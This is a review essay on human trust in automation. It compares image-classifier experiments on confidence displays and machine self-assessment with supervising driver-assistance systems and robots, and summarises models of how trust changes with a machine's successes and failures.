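# Human trust in automation: do findings from image classification hold for driving and robotic assistance?

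## The question, the two kinds of task and the basic terms

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. Autopilots, factory controllers, driver assistance systems and image classifiers all work well in some conditions and badly in others. Their users have to decide when to leave them alone and when to step in, usually without fully understanding how they work, and sometimes rely on them too much or too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, gives an example of each error. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and so reduced the benefits the controllers might have brought.

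Much of the recent evidence comes from a more controlled setting, in which a person and an image classifier (software that assigns a picture to a category such as "ship" or "deer") work through the same photographs, and the person decides each time whether to accept the classifier's label. In an experiment of this kind, reported in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted a classifier more, and relied on it better, when it accurately estimated whether its own label was right. They expected the result to extend to more complex work with machines such as autonomous vehicles and robots, but wrote that future work would have to confirm it. They noted that the image task was not dynamic, that person and machine did essentially the same job, and that participants could check the machine after every picture, which is often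 not feasible outside the laboratory. In follow-up experiments, they wanted to give people other work at the same time and put them in situations where they might doubt their own ability.

Robotics researchers had already raised a similar doubt about methods for measuring trust that were developed in the highly structured setting of plant control. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* argued that these methods needed altering before they would suit robots in the open world. Evidence on control tasks does exist, though, and some of it is decades old. According to Lee and See, most experiments on trust in automation used "microworlds", simplified versions of real systems such as a pasteurisation plant or a car. Evidence from real use is much scarcer. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96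 publications that tried to bring people's trust into line with what a machine could do, and counted 40 online studies, 61 laboratory studies and no field studies.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, either another person or a machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. The possibility of harm in this definition raises a doubt about using photograph classification to study trust. Wischnewski and colleagues write that tasks with little at stake, such as classifying plants and animals, may be less suitable for triggering trust. Some experimenters try to compensate by paying participants for good performance. This probably helps, but losing a bonus is much less serious than a car crash.

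Reliance is the behaviour of accepting a machine's output or leaving the machine in control. Some authors call this "dependence" or "use". Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, uses "dependence" as the general term, limiting "reliance" to agreeing with a warning system when it signals that all is well and "compliance" to agreeing with its alarms. The broader sense of "reliance" is more useful for cars and robots, because most of their work doesn't involve alarms.

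Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because other factors also affect intentions and behaviour. Drivers may trust the automation and still prefer to drive because switching it on takes too much effort, or because their self-confidence, which is their belief about how well they would do the task without the machine, is higher than their trust. Drivers who intend to engage the automation may also run out of time to do so. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found only a low average correlation between trust and reliance.

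According to Lee and See, trust in a machine rests on beliefs about its performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including its reliability, the share of cases in which it performs correctly. Process is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for. A participant in an image experiment learns mostly about performance, one picture at a time. Someone who buys a car with driver assistance starts with an owner's manual and some idea of what the system is for, but may not yet have seen how it behaves.

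Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Too much trust is likely to lead to over-reliance, which means leaving a task to the machine when it will fail and the person could have done better. Too little trust is likely to lead to under-reliance, which means taking over a task when the machine would have succeeded. Lee and See call these failures misuse and disuse. Warmsley and colleagues more simply counted every machine error that the participant let through as over-reliance, whether or not the participant would have known the right label. This simplification hardly matters for clear photographs of ten familiar kinds of object, but it matters a good deal for driving, because a driver who lets the car brake badly has relied on it too much only if the driver would have braked better.

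Calibrated trust and sensible reliance are different things, but researchers seldom measure them separately. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that studies use much the same measures for both, such as how often users follow the machine's predictions. On such a measure, a driver who judges the car accurately but reacts too late would look the same as one who trusts it too much.

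Trust can also be right on average but wrong in nearly every case, and Lee and See describe this with two finer terms, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large difference in capability between two machines produces only a small difference in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. The classifier in Warmsley and colleagues' experiment was right 80% of the time overall, but it recognised ships 99% of the time and aeroplanes only half the time. Someone who expected it to be right 80% of the time on every kind of picture would have been well calibrated to its overall accuracy but would have trusted it far too much on aeroplanes. In Lee and See's terms, this person's trust lacked functional specificity.

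A car's functions differ from one another far more than classifying ships differs from classifying aeroplanes. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), on vehicles that talk with the driver as well as drive, treats it as an open problem whether experience with one capability gives people accurate or misplaced expectations about another. A pleasant conversation after a botched manoeuvre could restore the driver's acceptance even though the driving has not improved.

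Temporal specificity applies the same idea to time. Trust with high temporal specificity follows the machine's capability from moment to moment, so it drops when snow starts to fall and the automation copes less well. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of lay users and explainable AI, includes this requirement in its account of calibration, which concerns whether trust and reliance track what the system can do under the conditions its users meet.

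### Sorting photographs and supervising a car

Labelling photographs is a static classification task, in which the items are separate and one answer does not change the next item. Driving is a dynamic control task, in which the situation keeps changing and each action affects what happens next. The table compares sorting photographs with a classifier to supervising a car that steers and maintains its own speed on a motorway.

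| | Sorting photographs | Supervising a car |
|---|---|---|
| Who does what | Person and machine both label the same picture | The car steers and sets the speed; the driver watches the car and the road |
| If the person does nothing | The machine's label stands and the next picture appears | The car drives on, and any error continues with it |
| When errors show | Usually at once, if the experimenter gives the right answer | Within a second, much later, or never |
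| Time to decide | The same for every picture | Whatever the traffic allows |
| Effect on later events | None on the next picture | Every action changes the car's speed or position, and so the next decision |
| Knowledge of one's own ability | Good when the pictures are clear | Doubtful, above all for rare emergencies |

The two kinds of task differ in how a person can check the machine. Someone sorting photographs can form their own answer and compare it with the machine's. A supervising driver has no second set of steering commands to compare with the car's, and has to infer from the car's movements whether its sensors have detected the lorry ahead.

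A driver who brakes early never learns whether the car would have braked. In Warmsley and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, participants had five seconds to decide whether to step in, and the classifier's label appeared on the screen afterwards either way, so anyone who had stepped in unnecessarily found out immediately. Lee and See make the general point that people can watch automation that supplies information even when they ignore it, but can observe automation that carries out actions only while they rely on it. For the same reason, researchers can count under-reliance exactly in a picture task but mostly have to guess at it in a real car.

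Wischnewski and colleagues make a related distinction between cooperation, where the user accepts or rejects each piece of advice, and delegation, where the user accepts or rejects the system as a whole. They classify autonomous vehicles as delegation and argue that delegation requires more trust because the person depends more on the machine. This classification fits a car whose occupant has stopped watching the road, but it fits a supervised car less well because the driver can turn the system off at any moment by touching the brake and turn it back on a minute later.

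The last row of the table is mostly about how well people can judge their own ability. Most adults know they can tell a ship from a deer, but far fewer have any idea how well they would handle a sudden swerve after watching a car drive itself for twenty minutes. Patton cites research in which people were often overconfident, especially in difficult tasks.

Assistive robots mostly resemble the car, but some use shared control, in which human and machine commands combine into one action. For example, a powered wheelchair may adjust its user's joystick movements so that the chair clears a door frame. The user then never fully hands over control or takes it back. Lee and See warned early on that treating reliance as all-or-nothing was a convenient simplification, and that reliance is often a matter of degree.

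### Three meanings of "dynamic"

The word "dynamic" is ambiguous in this literature because it can describe a changing environment, automation that someone can switch on and off, or reliability that changes over time.

When Warmsley and colleagues call their own task "not dynamic", they are referring to the environment. Psychologists who study dynamic decision making also use the word this way, for tasks in which decisions depend on one another and must be made in real time, while the situation changes both by itself and in response to the person's actions.

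Patton writes in a dissertation that few researchers have tested whether findings from static automation hold in dynamic automation. This question resembles Warmsley and colleagues' but differs from it, because Patton calls automation "static" if it is always present and "dynamic" if it is present only when someone, typically the user, turns it on. An image classifier with an off switch would therefore count as dynamic, even if it classified only still photographs. The dissertation also uses "dynamic" to describe the environment, when it calls an exercise in detecting hostile ships a "dynamic decision making task".

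*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* studied "dynamically reliable automation", meaning automation whose reliability changes over time. Eighty people recruited online judged whether still images had more orange or more blue pixels, which were split 51 to 49. An automated assistant of this kind gave them recommendations.

Motorway driving is dynamic in all of these ways. Traffic moves, the driver can switch the system off, and rain or worn lane markings can change how well the system works. If drivers behave differently from people who label photographs, any of these could be the reason, and a driving study alone will rarely show which. This is a good reason to run modest experiments, like the one with orange and blue pixels, that change one factor and hold the rest constant.

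### Levels of driving automation

The standard classification of driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineering body that writes many of the car industry's standards. It runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, a car that can drive itself wherever a person could. Levels 2 and 3 matter most for trust because the person still has a role.

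At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but the driver remains fully responsible. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, describes this as "you drive, you monitor", and a handout from PAVE (2026), a public education campaign on automated vehicles, adds that people are driving even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving in the conditions it was built for, such as a traffic jam, and the person may stop watching the road but must drive when the system requests it. A takeover is the moment when a person resumes control, whether on request or unprompted.

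A Level 2 system may fail without warning, so the driver has to notice unaided when to take over. With a Level 3 system, the driver waits for a request to take over and has to trust that it will come in time. The request may be based on machine self-assessment, which is the machine's estimate of how likely it is to be right or to succeed in the case at hand. A confidence display is any sign that shows this estimate to the user, such as a percentage or a coloured bar.

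The classifier in Warmsley and colleagues' experiment displayed the words "I Need Assistance", much like a Level 3 car's request for the driver to take over. But its participants already had the picture in front of them, whereas a Level 3 driver may be writing an email and have to catch up on what is happening on the road. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Trust in automated vehicles* that such activities also make it harder for drivers to calibrate their trust, since people cannot learn from driving they did not watch.

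### From watching a machine to relying on it

Trust and reliance affect each other in a loop, which Lee and See describe for automation in general and Walker and colleagues describe for cars. A person forms some degree of trust by observing the machine or hearing about it beforehand, then compares that trust with their confidence in their own ability. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes the classic model, in which reliance becomes more likely when trust exceeds self-confidence. The person then relies on the machine or intervenes, and the result changes what they expect the next time.

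The loop can magnify small differences in initial trust. Someone who distrusts a system leaves it off and so sees little that could change their mind, while someone slightly more willing to use it sees it work and trusts it more. Lee and See note that this can lead people to fully manual or fully automatic control. People with high trust also check the system less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

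How much a person learns from each round depends on the situation the machine faced. Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure a driver's experience by the number of distinct situations encountered rather than by hours or kilometres. In their view, a driver who has watched the car hold its lane through a hundred wide motorway curves has little more experience than a beginner.

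## What image classification experiments found

Two experiments tested whether people trust an image classifier more when they can see how confident it is, and they produced different results. In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021) found no increase in trust. Warmsley and colleagues modelled their experiment on that one but used better confidence scores, and found a large increase. The two experiments also differed in other ways, and later studies help show which differences mattered.

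### Checking a label against the picture

Ingram and colleagues asked 74 people, most of them university students, to work through 160 photographs with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For each photograph, participants first rated how familiar its contents were. They then saw AlexNet's label and rated its accuracy and their overall trust in the classifier on sliders from 0 to 100. Finally, they kept the label or replaced it with their own. The researchers chose the photographs so that half of the labels were wrong, and they cropped and blurred half of the photographs to make the labels harder to judge.

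| | Mean trust (0–100) | Labels accepted | Familiarity of the picture (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, clear picture | 72 | 87% | 93 |
| Right label, blurred picture | 51 | 60% | 41 |
| Wrong label, blurred picture | 36 | 31% | 30 |
| Wrong label, clear picture | 24 | 7% | 92 |

People judged the classifier by comparing its label with what they could see. When the picture was clear, they accepted most of the right labels and rejected nearly all of the wrong ones. When it was blurred, trust was 21 points lower after a right label and 12 points higher after a wrong one than with clear pictures, so it depended less on whether the label was right. The classifier was equally accurate on clear and blurred pictures, but people were less able to check its labels on the blurred ones.

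Part of this drift may come from the slider, which returned to 50 before every picture, so unsure participants had little reason to move it far. But participants kept or replaced labels without using a slider, and those decisions followed the same pattern. A bigger problem is that the blurred pictures with wrong labels were also less familiar than those with correct labels, which may explain some of the difference between the two groups.

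Ingram and colleagues told participants to rate their trust on the whole experience so far, but participants seem to have rated mostly the label in front of them. Mean trust was 48 points higher after a right label on a clear picture than after a wrong one. Trust built up over dozens of pictures should hardly have changed from one to the next, and because the pictures came in random order, people had on average the same history with the classifier whichever kind of picture came next. Their ratings also depended on more than whether the label was right. When AlexNet labelled a rowboat as a speedboat, most people rejected the label but their trust stayed fairly high.

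People can only check a machine this way if they know how to do its job and have the same material. Both were true of the clear photographs, which is why trust in a classifier is so easy to correct. Supervising a car is more like judging the blurred photographs, because the driver cannot check the machine's work as directly.

The confidence displays made almost no difference to participants' trust or to how often they accepted labels. Each participant worked through 40 pictures with each of four displays. One gave no confidence information, one coloured the label red, yellow or green for low, medium or high confidence, one gave a percentage, and one showed a bar chart of the five most probable labels. Mean trust was 44.7 without confidence information, 45.3 with the bar chart, 45.6 with the colours and 47.5 with the percentage, differences small enough to be chance. Participants accepted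 between 45% and 47% of labels with every display. Even so, 93% named one of the three confidence displays as their favourite, and participants spent nearly three seconds longer on each picture when they had the bar chart.

Mean trust is a poor test of a confidence display, since a good display should raise trust in right labels and lower it in wrong ones. With equal numbers of each, the mean might not change. But the researchers also checked whether the displays widened the gap in trust between right and wrong labels, and found that they didn't. The displays also didn't help more with blurred pictures, where a hint would have been most useful. Ingram and colleagues suggested that the task may have been too easy for the information to matter, or that the classifier made too many errors for a better display to help.

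### A classifier that requests help

Warmsley and colleagues had another explanation, that the confidence scores were bad. A typical image classifier calculates a probability for every category and picks the category with the highest. Designers often display that probability as the machine's confidence, but training doesn't force it to match how often the label is right. A classifier's scores are well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the labels with a score of 70% are right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the neural networks of their day were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier.

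The weakness is common but not universal. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, but *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2025) still described accurate networks as often overconfident. Warmsley and colleagues did not examine AlexNet's scores on the Glasgow pictures, so their explanation of the earlier result is a hypothesis.

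To address this, the researchers added a second neural network that takes the features the classifier extracts from a picture. They trained it to output 1 when the classifier's label is right and 0 when it is wrong. On a sample of pictures, the classifier's ordinary probabilities for right and wrong labels overlapped heavily, while the second network's scores were mostly close to 1 for right labels and close to 0 for wrong ones.

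This separation helps a person more than calibration alone. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and displays "80%" beside every picture is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the person decide which labels to reject.

The experiment compared two versions of one classifier, both right 80% of the time. The ordinary version used the class probability as its confidence score, and the self-assessing version used the score from the second network. In both, the score also controlled when the screen showed a request for help. In the first round, a request appeared whenever the score was below a threshold, which started at 50%. The threshold fell by five points each time the participant ignored a request and rose by five points each time the participant stepped in without one.

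In the second round, the researchers replaced the threshold with a small neural network trained on first-round data to predict whether a participant would help, given the classifier's confidence and the participant's current trust. Another network estimated that trust from the recent trials, using the classifier's accuracy and confidence and whether the participant had gone along with the requests. The estimates were typically within about two points of the participant's own rating on a 100-point scale. But the screen showed participants their previous rating and their running average, which probably kept the ratings steady and easy to predict.

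On each trial, participants saw the picture, the team's score and either a request for help or a message that the classifier needed no help. If they stepped in, they typed a label, which became the team's answer. Otherwise, the team's answer was the classifier's label. Participants rated their trust at the end of the trial, after seeing the classifier's label and confidence. They had five seconds to guess whether the classifier would get the picture right, whereas participants in Glasgow could compare the label with the picture before deciding.

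The scoring discouraged participants from labelling every picture themselves. They earned 100 points on a trial if they relied on the classifier when it was right or took over when it was wrong, and nothing otherwise. Someone who labelled every picture correctly without the classifier would have had perfect accuracy but averaged only 20 points per trial.

### Whose errors lowered the team's accuracy

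Eight people took part in each round, and each worked through 50 pictures with each version. In the first round they reported about 34% more trust in the self-assessing version, and in the second about 52% more. The other measures improved in both rounds too. The averages per session in the first round were:

| | Ordinary version | Self-assessing version |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded takeovers | 9.37 | 4.1 |
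| Machine errors the person let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

These figures also show that participants made few mistakes in the labels they typed themselves. A classifier that is right 80% of the time makes about 10 errors in 50 pictures. Participants let 4.75 of these through with the ordinary version, which alone lowers the team's accuracy to 90.5%, and 2.37 with the self-assessing version, which lowers it to 95.3%. The reported accuracies were 90% and 95%, so typed labels can have added very few errors. Participants must have typed about 15 labels per session with the ordinary version and 12 with the self-assessing one, and on average at most about 0.5 of them can have been wrong.

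A participant working alone would therefore have been more accurate than either team. The classifier could save participants effort but could not correct them, so they only had to guess whether it needed help with a given picture, not whether they would do better. A driver deciding whether to take over from a car has to judge both, and *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* offers evidence only on whether people can tell when the machine needs help.

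Judging by the counts, participants using the ordinary version earned nothing on about 14 of the 50 trials and averaged roughly 72 points. A participant who never stepped in would have scored 80, so people using the ordinary version made the team more accurate but would have scored higher by leaving the machine alone. With the self-assessing version, the average was roughly 87. Participants saw their updated score just before they rated their trust, so some of the extra trust may have come from doing well.

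### Rival explanations of the gain in trust

All 16 participants were engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, the company that employed the researchers, and all had experience with AI. The researchers also have a patent application pending for the technology. The study's design still supports the result, since each person used both versions and the researchers balanced the order. The difference in trust in the first round was very large, at nearly two standard deviations. But eight colleagues per round is a small sample for estimating the size of that difference, and a confidence score might mean less to people who know less about AI.

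The cause of the gain is also unclear, because the self-assessing version both displayed more informative scores and requested help at better moments. Participants saw the request before they decided and the score only afterwards, so the fall in unneeded takeovers and missed errors is mainly evidence that well-timed requests help. The scores could have influenced these decisions only through what participants remembered from earlier pictures.

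The experiment also had no version without confidence scores or requests for help, so it cannot show whether a machine with a good self-assessment earns more trust than one that displays nothing. Ingram and colleagues compared confidence displays with no display, whereas Warmsley and colleagues compared a good self-assessment with a poor one. The ordinary version in the Warmsley experiment may have lost trust by requesting help with easy pictures and not with hard ones. If so, part of the 34% reflects trust lost through poor self-assessment.

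A simpler explanation for the different results is accuracy. AlexNet was right half the time in Glasgow, while the HRL classifier was right 80% of the time. People may have had no use for confidence information from a classifier that was wrong so often. Ingram tested this idea in a follow-up experiment, reported in the doctoral thesis *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023). In the experiment, 49 people labelled 240 pictures with a newer classifier, which was right 90% of the time in some blocks and 60% in others. They saw no extra information, a confidence display, a heat map of the parts of the picture that had most influenced the classifier's label, or both the display and the heat map.

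The classifier's accuracy strongly affected trust. After a right label, mean trust was 76 in the blocks with 90% accuracy and 63 in those with 60%, so people considered the classifier's record as well as the current label. The confidence display again did not raise trust, even at 90% accuracy, where mean trust was 74.9 with no extra information and 74.8 with the display. In the 60% blocks, mean trust was 52.1 with no extra information, 55.5 with the confidence display, and 56.9 when people had the heat map as well, but this pattern was not statistically significant.

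So low accuracy alone does not explain why the confidence displays failed in Glasgow. Ingram suggests that trust in the 90% blocks may already have been too high to rise further, or that people needed little extra information from a classifier that was almost always right. The sample was also smaller than planned because of the Covid-19 pandemic, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, though probably not one as large as HRL's.

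People said they understood the classifier's decisions slightly better with the heat map (72 points) than with no extra information (69 points), but they did not trust the classifier more as a result.

Both of Ingram's experiments displayed the classifier's own probabilities, and neither included requests for help. Either of these differences from the HRL study could explain the gain seen there. Separating their effects would require an experiment that improves the confidence scores without adding requests for help.

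### Better scores when there is little time to check

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory have run similar experiments. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues (2024) gave 130 people recruited online one of two classifiers. One showed high confidence whether or not it was right, while the other's confidence better matched its accuracy. People with the better-calibrated classifier did better at the task. Over time, they also rated its performance more highly and became more willing to rely on it.

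*Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* (Meyers, Murry and colleagues, 2025) describes the task and what these participants wrote about it. Each screen showed 15 labelled pictures of cats and dogs, and participants had 15 seconds to correct any wrong labels. A green border meant the classifier was at least 80% confident in the label, and a yellow border meant it was less confident. About three labels per screen were wrong, so the classifier was as accurate as the one at HRL. Participants started with a $10 bonus and lost 25 cents for each picture that ended up with the wrong label.

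Users of the better-calibrated version commented several times as often that the classifier was accurate when it was confident. One wrote that "the green was correct approximately 95% of the time" and that the yellow was nearly always wrong.

This supports the view that better scores can help even if the system doesn't time its requests to suit the user, although a yellow border works much like a request to look again. It also suggests why the displays helped the Glasgow participants so little. They spent about 17 seconds on each picture, which was plenty of time to judge the label for themselves. The Air Force participants had one second per picture, so they gained a lot from knowing where to look first. Confidence information probably helps most when people are able to check the machine's answers but don't have time to check them all.

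A classifier that is often wrong can be worse when it is confident than when it is unsure. Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure about that?*, varied a classifier's accuracy and confidence separately. In most comparisons, people trusted the classifier with low accuracy and high confidence less than the others, and they worked more slowly and made more mistakes with it. According to Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, confidence mattered less in that work when the classifier was accurate, and people turned to the confidence information once performance dropped. This fits the thesis experiment, where a confidence display added nothing in the 90% blocks.

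Harris and colleagues also tested how people respond to warnings that flag every error. Their 130 participants had 18 seconds for each screen of 15 pictures, and all five wrong labels had yellow borders. For half the participants, the wrong labels were on pictures of cats and dogs, which the classifier was supposed to recognise. For the rest, they were on pictures of other small mammals, such as squirrels, which it had never learned to classify.

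People who saw errors on unfamiliar animals said they understood how the classifier worked better than people who saw errors on cats and dogs did. They corrected errors slightly faster but corrected fewer of them, averaging 4.25 out of five per screen compared with 4.57. The researchers suggest that this group may have become complacent, but add that such a small difference could be due to chance. Both groups were about equally willing to rely on the classifier.

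Some participants skipped the green pictures, but many checked them too. One had noticed that the classifier was wrong only when its confidence was low, but "ended up checking all the pictures anyway". People seem to want to check for themselves when they can, even if the machine's high-confidence answers have always been right.

### Pictures that people cannot judge for themselves

Confidence scores have a different effect when people can't easily tell whether a label is right. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to say which of three cities a photograph came from. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

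Only 29% of participants with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised that its confidence scores were off, and the groups reported similar levels of trust. But they adopted the AI's advice at different rates, 40% when it was underconfident, 57% when its confidence matched its accuracy and 70% when it was overconfident. Advice from the well-calibrated AI improved people's accuracy by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 7 for each of the others. Participants could not check the AI's suggestions and seem to have relied on the confidence scores shown with them.

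Warning participants about the AI's miscalibration did not significantly improve their final results. In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was over- or underconfident and gave them the right answer after every practice picture. About three quarters now recognised the miscalibration. Participants followed fewer wrong suggestions from the overconfident AI, but they also came to distrust its predictions in general and rejected more of the right ones.

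Good calibration may not be enough to change decisions. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, found that people's decisions followed a classifier's predictions more closely only after the researchers also adjusted the calibrated scores for the way people distort probabilities. Even then, people did not report trusting the model more. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that in breast cancer diagnosis, where the user is a trained specialist, low AI confidence clearly reduced trust and agreement, while high confidence raised trust only slightly.

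The best display also depends on how hard the picture is to label. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, had 600 people label ordinary photographs and ones degraded by effects such as blur, snow or frost. Some participants had no help. Others saw the classifier's best guess with its probability, its ten best guesses with their probabilities, or a "prediction set", a list that is designed to contain the right label 95% of the time and gets longer when the classifier is less certain.

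On easy pictures, the lists were no better than the guesses with probabilities, and sometimes worse. On the degraded pictures, the lists had some advantage, especially when short. Ingram and colleagues found no such benefit for blurred pictures, but they measured trust and acceptance. Zhang and colleagues measured whether people chose the right label, and a display can improve people's answers without changing how much they trust the machine.

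People can learn to correct for inaccurate confidence scores if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots and an AI's claim about which colour had the most. There were equal numbers of each colour, so participants had to judge from the confidence score alone whether the AI was right. After each of 50 trials, they found out whether they had judged correctly.

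The AI was right half the time, and its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have been correct on 97% of trials. The researchers shifted all the scores up or down for some participants. In the overconfident version, the best strategy was to believe the AI only when its confidence was above about 75%. Participants in that group improved from 55% correct in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. Those who saw unshifted scores improved from 62% to 86%, and those who saw underconfident scores improved from 62% to 88%.

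Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple equation. If *c* is the confidence on the screen and *v* is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, then

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust, and *w* is how strongly they respond to the AI's confidence score. At a score of 50%, the last term is zero, so the person's estimate depends only on *b*. Participants began with a *b* of about 0.6, so they gave the AI about a 65% chance of being right when its score was 50%. After each trial, the model adjusts both numbers in proportion to the gap between the person's estimate and the outcome. Someone using an overconfident AI can correct for it by lowering *b* while still responding to the scores.

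Learning was much harder when the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong and participants had to make *w* negative. Accuracy in this group rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of the group failed to get more than 60% of the last 20 trials right, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, most of those who failed were largely ignoring the scores, even though the reversed scores were just as informative as the unreversed ones.

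## How trust changes as people watch a machine work

Li and Steyvers' participants learned how reliable an AI's confidence scores were because they got feedback after every trial. Many machines display no confidence score, so their users can judge them only by their past performance. Researchers have written simple equations for how trust changes with that performance, first for the operators of a simulated milk plant and later for people working with drones.

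### Counting successes and failures

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) bases its model on three patterns from earlier experiments. Trust carries over from one moment to the next, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it settles as a person gains experience with the same machine.

In the model, a person keeps two running counts, α for successes and β for failures. Each success adds a weight *w*ₛ to α, and each failure adds a weight *w*f to β. The starting values of α and β stand for what the person expects before seeing the machine work. The two counts define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each value between 0 and 1 is, and predicted trust is the average, or expected value, of that curve:

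trust = α / (α + β)

Suppose someone starts with a count of 1 for successes and 1 for failures, which gives a trust of 0.5, and then watches a classifier label 40 pictures correctly and 10 wrongly. If successes and failures both have a weight of 1, trust becomes 41/52, or 0.79, close to the classifier's actual reliability of 80%. If failures have a weight of 2, trust becomes 41/62, or 0.66.

More experience does not close this gap. For a machine with reliability *r*, trust in the model settles at

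*r* *w*ₛ / (*r* *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*f)

A person who counts failures double therefore settles at a trust of about 0.67 in a machine that is right 80% of the time, however long they watch it. The gap between trust and reliability is much smaller for very reliable machines. At 99% reliability, the same person's trust settles at 0.98.

Trust becomes more stable over time because each new event is a smaller share of all the events seen so far. If all events have equal weight, a failure after five successes lowers trust from 0.86 to 0.75, while another failure after the 50 pictures lowers it from 0.79 to 0.77.

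Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people who flew four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats. They had help from an automatic detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model predicted these ratings with a typical error of about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 points for an older kind of model, described below. It needed each person's first ten ratings and an occasional rating after that. The model suited some people better than others. Some participants' trust swung up and down throughout, and four reported almost no trust from start to finish.

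These participants were steering drones, but they rated their trust after a series of separate detections, each with a clear result. The evidence is therefore closer to the picture experiments than one might expect from a drone study.

### How much more failures count

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how people's trust in an automated aid changes after each success or failure. They showed 75 people 150 photographs and later asked them, 40 times, which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, participants chose a picture, received a recommendation from the aid, made a final choice and found out whether it was correct. Then they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. On average, trust fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points after a wrong recommendation and rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points after a right one.

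Someone who weighed failures and successes equally would show much the same pattern, so it is not strong evidence that people give failures extra weight. In the example with 50 pictures and equal weights, one more failure lowers trust by 1.5 points and one more success raises it by 0.4, because another success hardly changes the record of a machine that is usually right.

Trust after the last trial is better evidence. It averaged 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the one that was right 80% of the time and 82 for the one that was right 90% of the time, in each case below the aid's reliability. If trust had settled by then, Guo and Yang's formula implies that participants gave a failure about 1.8, 1.4 and 2.0 times the weight of a success. Counting failures double is therefore a reasonable approximation, although a slider running from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust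 it completely" doesn't really measure a percentage.

The same machine error also reduced trust more when it did harm. Trust fell by 5.0 points when participants had chosen the right picture but switched to the aid's wrong answer, and by 3.7 points when they ignored the bad advice. It rose more when good advice corrected a mistake than when it confirmed a right answer. If drivers react in the same way, someone who brakes in time after the car misses an obstacle will lose less trust in the car than someone who crashes, even though the car made the same error.

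### The order and gravity of errors

A simple count of right and wrong labels also ignores the order in which they come. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested whether the timing of an error affects people's trust. They asked 364 people to play the part of a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. Each participant saw a classifier label 14 images. It either made no errors or raised one false alarm, which came first, last or somewhere in between. Other people had already rated the possible false alarms as severe or minor.

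Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came on the last image. When a minor error came there instead, trust was 3.35. In pairwise comparisons, the effect was statistically significant only for the military role. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no errors, the evidence that timing and severity interacted was no longer significant.

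Freel and colleagues attribute the effect of timing to people giving more weight to recent events. But people who saw the error first then watched 13 correct judgements before rating their trust, while people who saw it last had no chance to regain trust. One participant who saw the error first wrote that the classifier went from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Because participants gave only one rating, at the end, the experiment can't show how far trust fell when the error occurred.

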